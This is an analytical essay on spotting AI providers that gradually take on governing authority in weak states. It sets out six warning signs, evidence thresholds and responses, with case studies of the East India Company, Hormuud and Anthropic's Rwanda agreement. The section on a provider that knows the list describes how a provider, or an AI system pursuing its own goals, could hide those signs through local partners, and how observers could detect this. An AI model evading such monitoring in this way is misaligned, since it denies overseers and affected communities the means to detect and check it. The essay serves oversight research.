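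High accuracy can be meaningless when events are rare. If 2% of providers are gaining authority, an observer who clears every provider will be right 98% of the time. Soltani, Springman and Wibbels (2025), in *New Approaches to Forecasting Civil Violence and Geopolitical Crises*, warn that a model can look accurate just because nothing happened while researchers were testing it. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) adds that a model designed to minimise its errors will tend not to predict new conflicts, and suggests rewarding correct warnings heavily. A donor who judged the team only by its false alarms would likewise encourage it to stay silent.

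### Adoption is not disempowerment

Even an accurate measurement may be of the wrong thing. David Krueger, an AI researcher and co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, is among those who object that the number of people using AI does not show whether they are losing power. Programmers who have AI write all their code may simply be getting more done. In the district, a farmer who consults the system every day may understand his rights better than before.

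The objection applies to some measures of every sign. The table separates measures that can rise just because more people use the service from those that would matter even if few people used it.

| Sign | Can rise with use alone | Better evidence of lost control |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Share of consultations | Share of people who cannot reach a working fallback |
| Rules and sanctions | Number of suspensions | People without accounts who obey |
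| Fees | Total revenue | People who tried to avoid the charge and failed |
| Disputes | Messages about quarrels | Losers who obey verdicts they dislike |
| Officials | Number of offices using the system | Officials who stop overruling the company |
| Audit and exit | Cost of retraining staff | Refusal of a safe audit; penalties for people who leave |

Displacement is the sign most vulnerable to the objection. Few people keep a paper map now that they have one on their phone, but losing that fallback has not put them under the map company's authority. Exit cost is also vulnerable, because people find any useful service hard to give up. Fees are slightly less so, provided the observer has evidence that people tried to avoid them. The measures of rules, disputes and officials in the right-hand column withstand the objection well because they concern who obeys or overrules whom. RAND's metrics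 also avoid it, since they count who can decide something, not who uses the system.

Krueger's point also means that low use is no reassurance, since a chatbot that receives few messages may still settle many disputes.

People who raise the objection suggest supplementing usage figures with interviews. The interviewer could ask the farmer about the last time he disagreed with the system and what he did next. If he ignored it and planted anyway, the system is his adviser. If he cannot remember ever disagreeing, the answer is harder to interpret, because he may be satisfied or he may have stopped thinking about its advice.

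### Which signs count most

A sign helps distinguish a provider that governs from one that is only popular if popular providers seldom show it. By that standard, the strongest signs are that people without accounts follow the company's rules on matters outside its services, and that people who lose disputes over land or family obey its verdicts. A good product can explain why customers are loyal, but it doesn't easily explain why a family that has never used it would leave a field unplanted to comply with the company's rules.

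The next strongest sign is that officials with ties to the company protect it when a regulator challenges it. Refusing every safe form of audit is also fairly strong evidence, though the company may only be hiding poor work. Charging fees is weaker evidence, because monopolists do it too. Displacement and the difficulty of leaving are the weakest signs, although both make the company's penalties harder to escape.

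A good objection to this ranking is that the strongest signs probably appear late. By the time people who lose disputes obey the company's verdicts, the company already has authority. Displacement is weak evidence that a company governs, but noticing it may give a ministry time to keep its land clerk. A team that wants to prevent a takeover might reasonably rank displacement first.

The strongest signs are also the hardest to measure. Suppose non-users obey a provider in 60% of the districts where it is gaining authority and in 5% of the others, a likelihood ratio of 12. But frightened people hide their obedience, so a survey detects only half of the cases. It also finds obedience in 10% of the districts where there is none, because people confuse the company with the ministry. The survey would find obedience in 34% of the districts where a provider is gaining authority and 12% of the others.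 The ratio falls to about 2.8, and a well-measured contract penalty could be equally strong evidence.

The ranking rests on reasoning and on comparisons with gangs and rebels. Testing it would require a record of many AI providers, including some that became rulers.

### Whether the signs come in order

If the signs usually appeared in the same order, an observer could tell how far a provider had gone. Research on rebel groups offers the best chance of finding such an order. *What is rebel governance?* (Albert, 2022) introduced a dataset of 235 rebel groups active between 1945 and 2012. It records which of 25 governing institutions each group had in each year of its existence. Nearly 64% of the groups created at least one.

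The yearly records can show which institutions appear first and which appear together. Albert used them to study rebel strength and found that its relationship with institutions varies by institution. Institutions also became more common after the Cold War. *Rebel governance*, a study of the services that rebels provide, found no relationship between those services and military strength, or sometimes a negative one. These findings do not establish the order in which institutions appear, but they count against the idea that every group follows the same sequence as it grows stronger. They are consistent with Lessing's remark that governing functions need not increase together.

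Rebels who take territory often set up police, courts and taxes early. Health care, schools and civil registries tend to come later, because they need money, trained staff and secure control. An AI provider would probably take on these functions in the opposite order. The company in the district began with clinics, payments and land records, and will acquire courts and taxes later, if at all. An observer who expected it to behave like a rebel group would find those first services reassuring, even though they give the company leverage.

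Dependence will probably come before effective penalties, but the order could differ, because people may obey a trusted system while they still have alternatives. The team should therefore record the date it first saw each sign, and not dismiss a sign because one expected before it is missing.

Dates are useful only if the team keeps its definitions constant. Loken (2024), in *Women Gender and Rebel Governance*, counts a rebel justice system only if it has jurisdiction over civilian disputes or crimes. By the same rule, a panel for complaints about failed payments would not count as the company's court.

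### A provider that knows the list

A provider that has read the list of signs can make them disappear without giving up any power. Its managers could do this deliberately, and so could an AI system pursuing its own goals, since a published list may well be in its training data. Any list of signs has this problem, and so do published forecasts. Mueller and Rauh assume that their model will stay as accurate as it was in the past, and admit that this is realistic only if publishing forecasts does not change how the model performs.

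The company can hide the signs most easily by working through local partners. Suppose it stops charging its 3% fee and the traders' association introduces a 3% market levy, the village elders announce the planting rule as their own, and a local charity delivers the verdicts. On paper, the company no longer collects the money, sets the rule or judges anyone.

An observer can trace where the levy goes. If the association keeps a sixth of it and pays the rest to the company for "software", the company is still collecting a charge of 2.5%. The elders are harder to judge because they may sincerely agree with the company, but the blind test suggested earlier for officials would help. If the elders follow the system's recommendation in 57 of 60 boundary disputes (95%), but agree with it in only 18 of 30 similar cases (60%) when they have not seen it, the system is probably influencing their decisions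 heavily. An observer can also check what happens to partners who refuse. If a charity delivers a different verdict and loses its contract the next month, the company was controlling the verdicts.

A provider can also split itself into apparently unrelated companies, with one running the clinics, another the payments and a third the land register. Shared owners are one clue, but a better test is whether someone suspended by one company also has trouble getting service from the other two. If the provider behaves well only when the team is visiting, the team should choose its dates and villages at random and keep them private until after the visits.

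Scores with published cut-offs are particularly easy to manipulate. If 7 points out of 12 trigger a warning, the company can aim for 6 by making the concessions that matter least to it. Rao advises forecasters to look for actions that can't be faked with an easy announcement, and the same test works here. The company can promise to let people leave without giving anything up, but if the ministry holds a complete copy of the land register, it has a real alternative. If the company lowers its score by handing over that copy, it loses some of its leverage, and the team should welcome the result.

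Rivals can also manipulate the signs. A competitor that wants the contract might pay people to complain about unfair suspensions, so the team should examine favourable and unfavourable evidence with equal care.

### What a warning should trigger

How confident the team must be depends on what it wants to do. Mueller and Rauh's framework weighs the cost of an intervention against the harm it might prevent. An intervention is worthwhile if

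probability of the danger × chance that the intervention works × harm prevented > cost of the intervention

In one example, a conflict costs $100 billion and an intervention costs $1 billion. If the intervention prevents the conflict a quarter of the time, its expected savings equal its cost when the probability of conflict is 4%. If it works only 5% of the time, that probability rises to 20%. When the researchers applied these figures to their own forecasts, the best thresholds for intervening were 4.7% and close to 20%. In this example, 16% of the warnings would have been right, and the interventions would still have been worthwhile.

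The district has to count the harm to people who lose a service they need as part of a response's cost. The table below uses invented figures and assumes that rule by the company would do $50 million of harm. Each range shows where one response does more good, after subtracting its cost, than the other two responses or doing nothing.

| Response | Cost, including harm to users | Chance that it works | Best range |
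|---|---|---|---|
| Ask questions and obtain copies of records | $0.2 million | 10% | 4% to 25% |
| Independent audit and a paid fallback | $4 million | 40% | 25% to 64% |
| Replace the company | $20 million | 90% | Above 64% |

When its confidence is low, the team should put its findings to the company privately, check the weakest evidence again and encourage the ministry to obtain regular copies of its data. These steps take little effort and are useful even if the company is innocent, since any supplier can go bankrupt. The team should not accuse the company in public, because a nervous donor might withdraw and close the clinics over a suspicion that is probably wrong.

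With moderate confidence, the ministry should press for an independent audit, pay for nurses and clerks who can work without the system, and stop giving the company new services. It could also separate the accounts, so that a farmer no longer loses his wages over a land dispute. Publishing the evidence is justified at this level of confidence if the team includes the company's reply and protects its sources.

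High confidence that the company is accumulating governing authority justifies replacing it or placing its services under public control, but not switching those services off overnight. The ministry should first secure the records and test a replacement, then move one service at a time where it can. Outside observers cannot order any of this, but they can give their evidence to the ministry, a court or the donors, and warn them how many patients would have nowhere else to get care if the services stopped.

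The table also shows the harm of counting repeated signs as independent. Six signs that merely repeat one another justify a probability of 6%, which is only enough to warrant asking questions and copying records. A team that treated the signs as independent would calculate 94% and recommend replacing the company. At the true probability of 6%, replacement would prevent an expected $2.7 million of harm but cause $20 million of harm.

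Expelling a harmless provider may leave people with no other service. Suppose an observer assessed 1,000 providers, 20 of which were gaining authority, with a method as accurate as Goldstone and colleagues' model. The observer would flag about 17 of the 20, along with about 186 of the other 980. If governments expelled every flagged provider, they would expel about 11 harmless providers for each dangerous one. If each of those harmless providers had 2,000 patients with no other nurse, about 372,000 people would lose their care.

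Governments can reduce this risk by having people examine a warning before anyone acts on it. The European Union's security research institute (EUISS 2024) describes an EU system that combines statistical forecasts of conflict with qualitative and intelligence assessments. Officials then decide which cases matter most and plan preventive work. But according to GSDRC, a research service on governance and development, analysts tend to predict too much stability because they look for the kinds of trouble a country has had before. In the district, for example, an experienced official might see no danger in a company that has never threatened anyone. GSDRC recommends studying both predictions when analysts and a model disagree.

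The team should also give decision-makers a range. In *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge*, Hegre, Vesco and Colaresi (2025) argue that a distribution of possible outcomes is closer to what policymakers need than a single figure. If the probability is 16% under the most plausible assumption about how the signs overlap, but could be as low as 6% or as high as 40%, the ministry can start with the inexpensive steps and prepare for an audit.

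The company's response to those steps is further evidence. If it withdraws the planting rule within a month of receiving a private letter, it may have started governing without intending to and be willing to stop. If it suspends the families who spoke to the team, the ministry has reason to order the audit at once.

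## The signs applied to three providers

The company in the district is hypothetical, so it can only illustrate the six signs. Three real organisations allow a rough test of them. The East India Company began as a trader in Bengal and became its ruler. Hormuud, a telecom and mobile-money company, grew in Somalia after the state collapsed. Anthropic, the only one of the three that supplies AI, signed an agreement with the government of Rwanda in February 2026.

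For each provider, a sign counts as present if there is evidence for it, absent if there is evidence against it, and unknown if there is too little evidence either way.

### The East India Company in Bengal

The East India Company was an English firm with a royal monopoly on trade with Asia. In Bengal, then one of the richest provinces of the Mughal empire, it bought cotton and silk cloth and paid mostly in silver. In 1698 it acquired the right to collect rents in three villages, which grew into Calcutta. In 1717 the emperor exempted its trade from customs duties in return for 3,000 rupees a year. Company employees used the exemption passes for their own goods and sold passes to local merchants, which cost the nawab, the province's ruler, a good deal of revenue.

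By 1750 several of the signs were visible in Calcutta. The company made rules for the town, collected rents and duties there, and ran a court that could fine, jail or flog Indian residents. It also quarrelled with the nawab's customs officers over whose goods the passes covered. Outside the town, however, the nawab still governed, and his state was not weak. He taxed Bengal effectively and could stop the company's trade when he wanted money from it.

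The Dutch and French trading companies also collected rents and judged residents in their settlements upriver of Calcutta, at Chinsurah and Chandernagore, but neither company ever ruled Bengal. An observer who warned about Calcutta on these grounds would have had to warn about those two towns as well.

The company's ties to the nawab's court and bankers became decisive shortly before it took power. In 1756 a new nawab, Siraj ud-Daulah, ordered the company to pull down new fortifications and hand over a fugitive. It refused, and he captured Calcutta. Company and British forces from Madras retook the town in January 1757. The Jagat Seths, a banking family that financed the nawab's court, then backed a plot to replace Siraj with one of his commanders, Mir Jafar, and the company joined it. At the battle of Plassey that June, about 3,000 company troops defeated the nawab's far larger army, because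 Mir Jafar and other plotters kept much of it out of the fighting. Mir Jafar became nawab and paid the company and its officers enormous sums.

After Plassey the signs spread well beyond Calcutta. In 1760 the company replaced Mir Jafar with his son-in-law, Mir Qasim, who gave it the revenue of three districts to pay for its troops. Agents working for its employees forced people to buy and sell at prices the agents chose. In May 1762 a sergeant in Bakarganj, in eastern Bengal, complained that people had once gone to the public court for justice, but now every agent judged cases in his own house. In 1763 Mir Qasim abolished customs duties for everyone to end the company's advantage. The company went to war with him and in October 1764 defeated him and his allies, including the emperor, at Buxar.

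In August 1765 the emperor granted the company the *diwani*, the right to collect the revenue of Bengal and two neighbouring provinces, in return for 2.6 million rupees a year. The company could now use this revenue to buy cloth in Bengal. Local officials ran the collection until 1772, when the company's governor, Warren Hastings, took it over. He also set up a civil and a criminal court in each district, with appeals to Calcutta. Hastings reported that the company had collected more in 1771 than in 1768, although a famine between those years had killed a large part of the population.

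All six signs were therefore visible before 1765, though displacement took an unusual form. The company had driven out rival traders, capturing Chandernagore in 1757 and defeating a Dutch force in 1759, but had not replaced a public service that ordinary people used.

The company's army explains most of the result. Its silver gave Bengal's bankers a reason to want the company back in 1757, but the Dutch brought silver too. The plotters needed soldiers, and the company had just shown that it could retake a town. Military protection was also the one service the new nawabs could not do without, so Mir Qasim paid for it with three districts. The closest modern parallel would be a company that ran a government's police or military systems, not one that triaged patients.

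### Hormuud in Somalia

When Somalia's central government collapsed in 1991, its banks collapsed too, and hundreds of thousands of people lost their savings. *War, Peace and the Circulation of Mobile Money Across the Somali Territories* (Iazzolino and Stremlau, 2023) draws on a decade of interviews to describe how private money-transfer and phone companies filled the gap. The Barakaat group included the largest money-transfer company and the largest phone company until 2001, when the United States froze its assets on suspicion of links to al-Qaeda. The freeze shows how a false alarm about an essential provider can harm its customers. Thousands of them could no longer reach their money, and staff of the American commission on the September 11 attacks later reported that the FBI had not been able to substantiate any link to terrorism.

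Hormuud built on part of Barakaat's business in 2002 and launched mobile money in 2009. Its service, now called EVC Plus, holds balances in US dollars, which people trust more than shillings. ITWeb Africa's *Hormuud Telecom secures Somalia's first ever mobile money licence* cites estimates that more than 95% of shilling notes are counterfeit and that over two thirds of payments in Somalia go through mobile money. Garowe Online's *Somalia: Hormuud Telecom re-certified by GSMA for secure mobile money services* reports that more than 4.5 million people use EVC Plus every day and that over 145 aid organisations distribute money through it.

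These figures would trigger any warning sign based on market share. But the banks were gone long before Hormuud existed, so it mostly filled a gap. The suppliers it displaced were private. Iazzolino and Stremlau report that many small money-transfer firms lost much of their business as mobile money spread. A rival service, eDahab, has operated since 2015 but struggled to catch up. Hormuud therefore displaced some suppliers, but this is weak evidence of anything more than success.

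Hormuud seems to charge no tax-like fees, at least on ordinary transfers. *Centring Somalia's mobile money ecosystem in global debates*, a Hormuud article in Garowe Online, describes EVC Plus as free. An observer would still need to check what shops pay and what withdrawing cash costs. Hormuud itself pays taxes imposed by others. Somali telecom companies have fought the government over tax bills, and they pay substantial sums to al-Shabaab, the Islamist armed group that controls much of the countryside, to operate there. In April 2011 a different armed group, Ahlu Sunna, banned Hormuud from its territory in central Somalia for failing to pay $2,000 a month, and let it back a few weeks later.

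There is less evidence on rules. Hormuud's sister company in Somaliland, Telesom, can freeze a customer's money, block accounts and reverse a transfer without the recipient's consent. Hormuud may have the same powers, but they would apply to its own service, and it is unknown whether anyone obeys it on other matters. The pattern for disputes is clearer. Mobile-money companies investigate thefts and mistaken transfers and refer those they cannot resolve to the police or clan elders, so they stay near the bottom of the ladder of dispute settlement.

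Iazzolino and Stremlau go further than this verdict. They argue that mobile-money companies exercise "functional sovereignty" because they regulate themselves and handle disputes on their platforms, which are usually a state's jobs. The term fairly describes how much work the companies do in place of a state, but it does not show that they have governing authority, any more than eBay's dispute process shows that eBay does.

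The telecom companies cultivate officials, though some of the evidence for this is allegation. Iazzolino and Stremlau cite claims that public officials have financial interests in the companies. They also found that the companies hire from the dominant local clans so that employees' relatives will help protect company property and settle disputes over it. This may be a sensible precaution in a country with few working courts, but it also means that influential people stand to lose if the company does.

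The companies have a mixed record on audit, having sometimes encouraged regulation and sometimes undermined it. Hormuud worked with the central bank for over two years before it received the country's first mobile-money licence in February 2021. Dawan Africa's *Hormuud Telecom's EVC Plus re-certified by GSMA* reports that an outside firm audited the service in June and July 2025 against standards set by the GSMA, the mobile industry's association. Those standards cover matters such as fraud and consumer protection, but the details of payments to armed groups remain opaque. How easily users could leave is unknown.

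On this evidence, Hormuud is a false alarm. Several things could have kept it from ruling, and nobody has tested which mattered most.

The simplest explanation is that other people had the guns. Soon after Hormuud launched mobile money, with a limit of $2,000 per transaction, al-Shabaab banned it. The ban was so unpopular that the group relented, but cut the limit to $200. The service's popularity kept it running but gave Hormuud no authority over the militants who set its limits. Militants still occasionally force internet shutdowns in many areas, according to BuddeComm's *Somalia Telecoms Market Report* (2026).

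Hormuud also had little to gain from ruling. Every side in the war needed telephones, so it could keep its towers standing by serving them all, and claiming territory would have made it enemies. Clan elders were already settling disputes. Barakaat's fate had also shown how quickly a foreign government could cut off a Somali company that depended on dollars and international phone links.

The state now seems to be gaining power over the company. In January 2026 Hormuud began showing senders the recipient's full name, after 14 years in which people could be paid without revealing it. Dawan Africa's *Somalia's mobile money giant embraces transparency with new customer feature* (2026) treats the change as a sign that the government has gained leverage, and notes that every SIM card must be registered to a national ID by 2026. Who can search those records is worth watching, because a system that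 identifies nearly every payer would be valuable to any ruler.

### Anthropic's agreement with Rwanda

Rwanda's government collects taxes, runs services and enforces its laws throughout the country, so Rwanda does not fit the definition of a weak state. An agreement with such a government is evidence that Anthropic has a partner there, but not that the company has authority over anyone.

The agreement is a three-year memorandum of understanding, signed on 17 February 2026. According to Anthropic (2026), it has three parts. The company will support the health ministry's plans to eliminate cervical cancer and reduce malaria and maternal deaths. It will also give government software developers training, Claude, the programming tool Claude Code, and credits for building Claude into their own systems. Finally, the agreement formalises an education deal from November 2025, which included 2,000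 Claude Pro licences for educators and a Claude-based learning companion called Chidi.

More is public about the education deal than about the rest. Rwanda's Ministry of Education says in *ALX, Anthropic, and The Government of Rwanda Launch Landmark AI Learning Initiative* that Anthropic pays for the use of its model, the training company ALX does the teaching, and Rwanda makes no financial commitment. Educators and officials who complete the course get a year of free access. The three partners also have a joint working group whose findings will inform national policy on AI in education.

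In March, Harris (2026) reported in *Is Anthropic building Rwanda's AI future — or its dependence?* that Rwanda and Anthropic had not shared the details of their agreement. Anthropic did not respond to a request for comment before publication. The agreement sets no fixed numerical targets, according to The New Times' *Rwanda–Anthropic AI deal targets health, education gains*, so outsiders have no simple way to judge whether it has worked.

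Critics worry most about dependence and accountability. Ayantola Alayande, a researcher at the Global Center on AI Governance, told Harris that the deal was about adoption and "market capture", and that training public-sector programmers on one company's tools would lock the government into using them. He would rather companies invested in local computing power and in systems governments can run themselves.

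Sofi (2026) argues in *Anthropic is Becoming the Backbone of Rwanda's Government* that it is unclear who could hold Anthropic to account if it raised its prices or retired a model. The memorandum is non-binding, but the habits and software that develop around it may be hard to undo. No rule anywhere required a parliament, international body or civil society group to review it. Sofi compares the arrangement with clinical trials, in which review boards protect patients who had no part in the contract, and with Huawei, which built about 70% of Africa's 4G networks through commercial deals that some governments now find too costly to escape.

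Some of this criticism goes further than the public evidence. Sofi writes that Anthropic has already become load-bearing infrastructure and that health ministry workflows are being designed around its model. But Elizabeth Kelly, who runs the Anthropic team responsible for the partnership, told The New Times that AI "will be explored" as a tool in health and that specific applications were still to come. The comparison with Huawei may also exaggerate the exit cost, since a ministry can usually replace the model behind a piece of software more cheaply than a network of towers.

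The risk of lock-in depends on what the developers build. An ordinary database written with Claude Code will keep running without Anthropic, but a clinic tool that sends every question to Claude will need another model before the developers can leave. The licences themselves matter little, because all 2,000 would cost $480,000 a year at the American list price of $20 a month, and a national government could pay that or do without them.

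Both parties say the agreement will make Rwanda more capable. Kelly promises training that lets teachers, health workers and officials use AI "safely and independently", and Anthropic says it values local autonomy in how the technology is introduced. *Government of Rwanda and Anthropic strengthen partnership to advance AI for health*, by Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation, emphasises country ownership and quotes the minister, Paula Ingabire, on designing systems for national use that suit local needs. Among outsiders, the law professor Anupam Chander told Harris that access to the latest models could help African countries avoid falling further behind, though he warned Rwanda to make sure Anthropic did not misuse the country's data. Sofi also expects real benefits for health workers and students, and thinks Rwanda is making a calculated bet.

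Since the spring, the government has expanded its own capacity to manage AI. In June the cabinet approved a National AI Agency, the country's first institution dedicated to AI, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda: Govt to Set Up National Artificial Intelligence Agency* (2026). The agency builds on programmes such as the Rwanda AI Scaling Hub, which has about 25 billion Rwandan francs from partners including the Gates Foundation. In October President Paul Kagame appointed three senior officials to the agency. Its chief operations officer previously directed the hub, allAfrica reports, so that appointment, at least, is not a sign of a revolving door with Anthropic.

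Rwanda's leaders also talk openly about the danger of dependence. In July Kagame argued that Africa must create technology as well as consume it (Mwasa 2026, *Kagame Sets Out Three Priorities to Make AI Work for Everyone*). In September the prime minister set out three questions for deciding whether a country takes part in the AI economy or is merely a market for it (Whitehead 2026, *'A Market, Not a Participant'*). Speeches are easy to give, but a government that wanted to hide its dependence probably wouldn't give these.

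On 30 November, the partners reported first-year results from the education programme (Whitehead, 2026, *ALX, Anthropic and Rwanda Report First-Year Results of AI Learning Partnership*). An independent evaluation would be more useful than these self-reported results. Kenya has since signed a joint declaration with Anthropic that also covers skills and public-sector work (Nyambura, *Kenya signs AI deal with Claude to boost public-sector skills*). If such agreements keep spreading, an observer could compare countries that published their terms with those that did not.

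Displacement seems absent so far, because Rwanda has other suppliers. AJMC's *Gates Foundation, OpenAI Launch $50M AI Health Initiative in Africa* (2026) describes a programme to bring AI tools to 1,000 clinics by 2028, starting in Rwanda. MIT RAISE's *In Rwanda, first round of national Day of AI training* reports that a state programme with MIT had given basic AI training to over 5,000 teachers by the end of 2025, more than twice the number in Anthropic's deal.

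Tax-like fees are absent too, since the published terms charge the public nothing. There are no reports that Anthropic makes rules for Rwandans or settles their disputes, and nothing in the published terms suggests that it will. But nobody seems to have asked users, so rule-making and dispute settlement both count as unknown rather than absent.

Cultivation of officials is harder to assess. The parties announced the training and free credits openly, and these go mostly to teachers and developers. It is unknown whether the officials who oversee the agreement gain from it personally.

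Whether Anthropic resists audit or exit is also unknown. Rwanda has had a data protection law since 2021, and Harris notes that its AI policy requires organisations that process sensitive data to verify their safeguards regularly, so the state has some grounds to demand an inspection. Leaving could be difficult regardless of Anthropic's conduct, because Rwanda seems to have few AI specialists. In an opinion column, allAfrica's *Rwanda: From Policy to People* (2026), Carl Mabuka recalls looking for someone in Kigali to adapt a language model to Kinyarwanda, the national language. He found two people, neither of whom had time that year. One man's search is weak evidence, but UNDP's *Assessment of Rwanda's Potential in AI and Innovation* (2026) also lists a shortage of advanced AI talent and fragmented data systems as problems for the country.

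To replace these unknowns with answers, an observer would need:

- the full agreement, including how either side can end it
- the price of the tools once the free credits and licences run out
- a list of the government systems that send data to Claude, and of who can inspect their logs
- a test of how long each system would take to move to another model
- any jobs, trips or consulting work that Anthropic has given to officials with power over the agreement
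- a record of any public service that failed during the June suspension

Some of these facts would have to come from the government, which tolerates little public criticism, so an observer might find it easier to question the company than the ministry. In a strong state, the more likely danger may be that AI increases the government's own power over people, which the six signs do not measure.

### The three cases compared

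| Sign | East India Company, before 1765 | Hormuud | Anthropic in Rwanda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Present: drove out rival traders, largely by force | Present: dominant in payments, but mostly filled a gap | Absent so far: other suppliers are active |
| Rules and sanctions | Present: in Calcutta by 1750, more widely after 1757 | Unknown outside its own service | Unknown: none in the published terms |
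| Tax-like fees | Present: rents in Calcutta from 1698, district revenues by 1760 | Absent on ordinary transfers, by its own account | Absent: no charge to the public in the published terms |
| Dispute settlement | Present: a court in Calcutta, agents acting as judges by 1762 | Absent: unresolved cases go to police or elders | Unknown: none in the published terms |
| Cultivation of officials | Present: the plot of 1757 | Present: partly on the strength of allegations | Unknown: open training and credits, private ties unreported |
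| Resistance to audit and exit | Present: disputed checks on its passes, fought a nawab who ended its advantage | Unknown: passed an industry audit, but some payments are opaque | Unknown: exit terms unpublished |
| Outcome | Became the ruler | Has not become a ruler | Too early to tell |

The company had rules, fees and a court in Calcutta more than half a century before it ruled Bengal. The strongest signs should appear late, but these appeared early because they covered only one town. By 1762 they had reached people in distant districts who had never chosen to deal with the company, which made them far better evidence. An observer should therefore record where a sign appears and whom it affects, as well as whether it exists.

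Displacement was the most misleading sign. It would have drawn attention to Hormuud, which did not become a ruler, and away from the East India Company, which took power without first replacing a public service. Cultivation of officials was a more useful sign in Bengal, where it came just before the takeover, but it is also present in Somalia.

The list also omits who controls the soldiers, the fact that best separates the three cases. In Bengal the company had its own army, in Somalia armed groups could shut Hormuud out, and in Rwanda the state firmly controls the use of force. An observer should ask who controls the soldiers before looking for any of the signs. The signs are still needed, because the worry about AI providers is that one might come to govern without soldiers, and none of these cases tests that possibility.

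Of the 12 marks for the two existing providers, 6 are unknown. The East India Company has no unknowns, mainly because it left huge archives and Parliament investigated it in the 1770s. An observer in Calcutta in 1750 would also have marked many signs unknown.

Three selected cases cannot establish how accurate the list is. A list that identified only half of the providers that were going to rule, and wrongly flagged 30% of the rest, would still classify one ruler and two ordinary suppliers correctly about a quarter of the time (0.5 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.25). The three cases here are even weaker evidence, because Rwanda's outcome is not yet known and the East India Company's was famous before the list was written. None of the cases involves both an AI provider and a weak state.

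A fairer test would start with a whole group of suppliers, such as every European trading company in Asia in 1700 or every mobile-money operator in a fragile state in 2010. People who did not know what happened next would check each supplier for the signs, using only records from that year. The Dutch and French companies in Bengal would then count as much as the English one.
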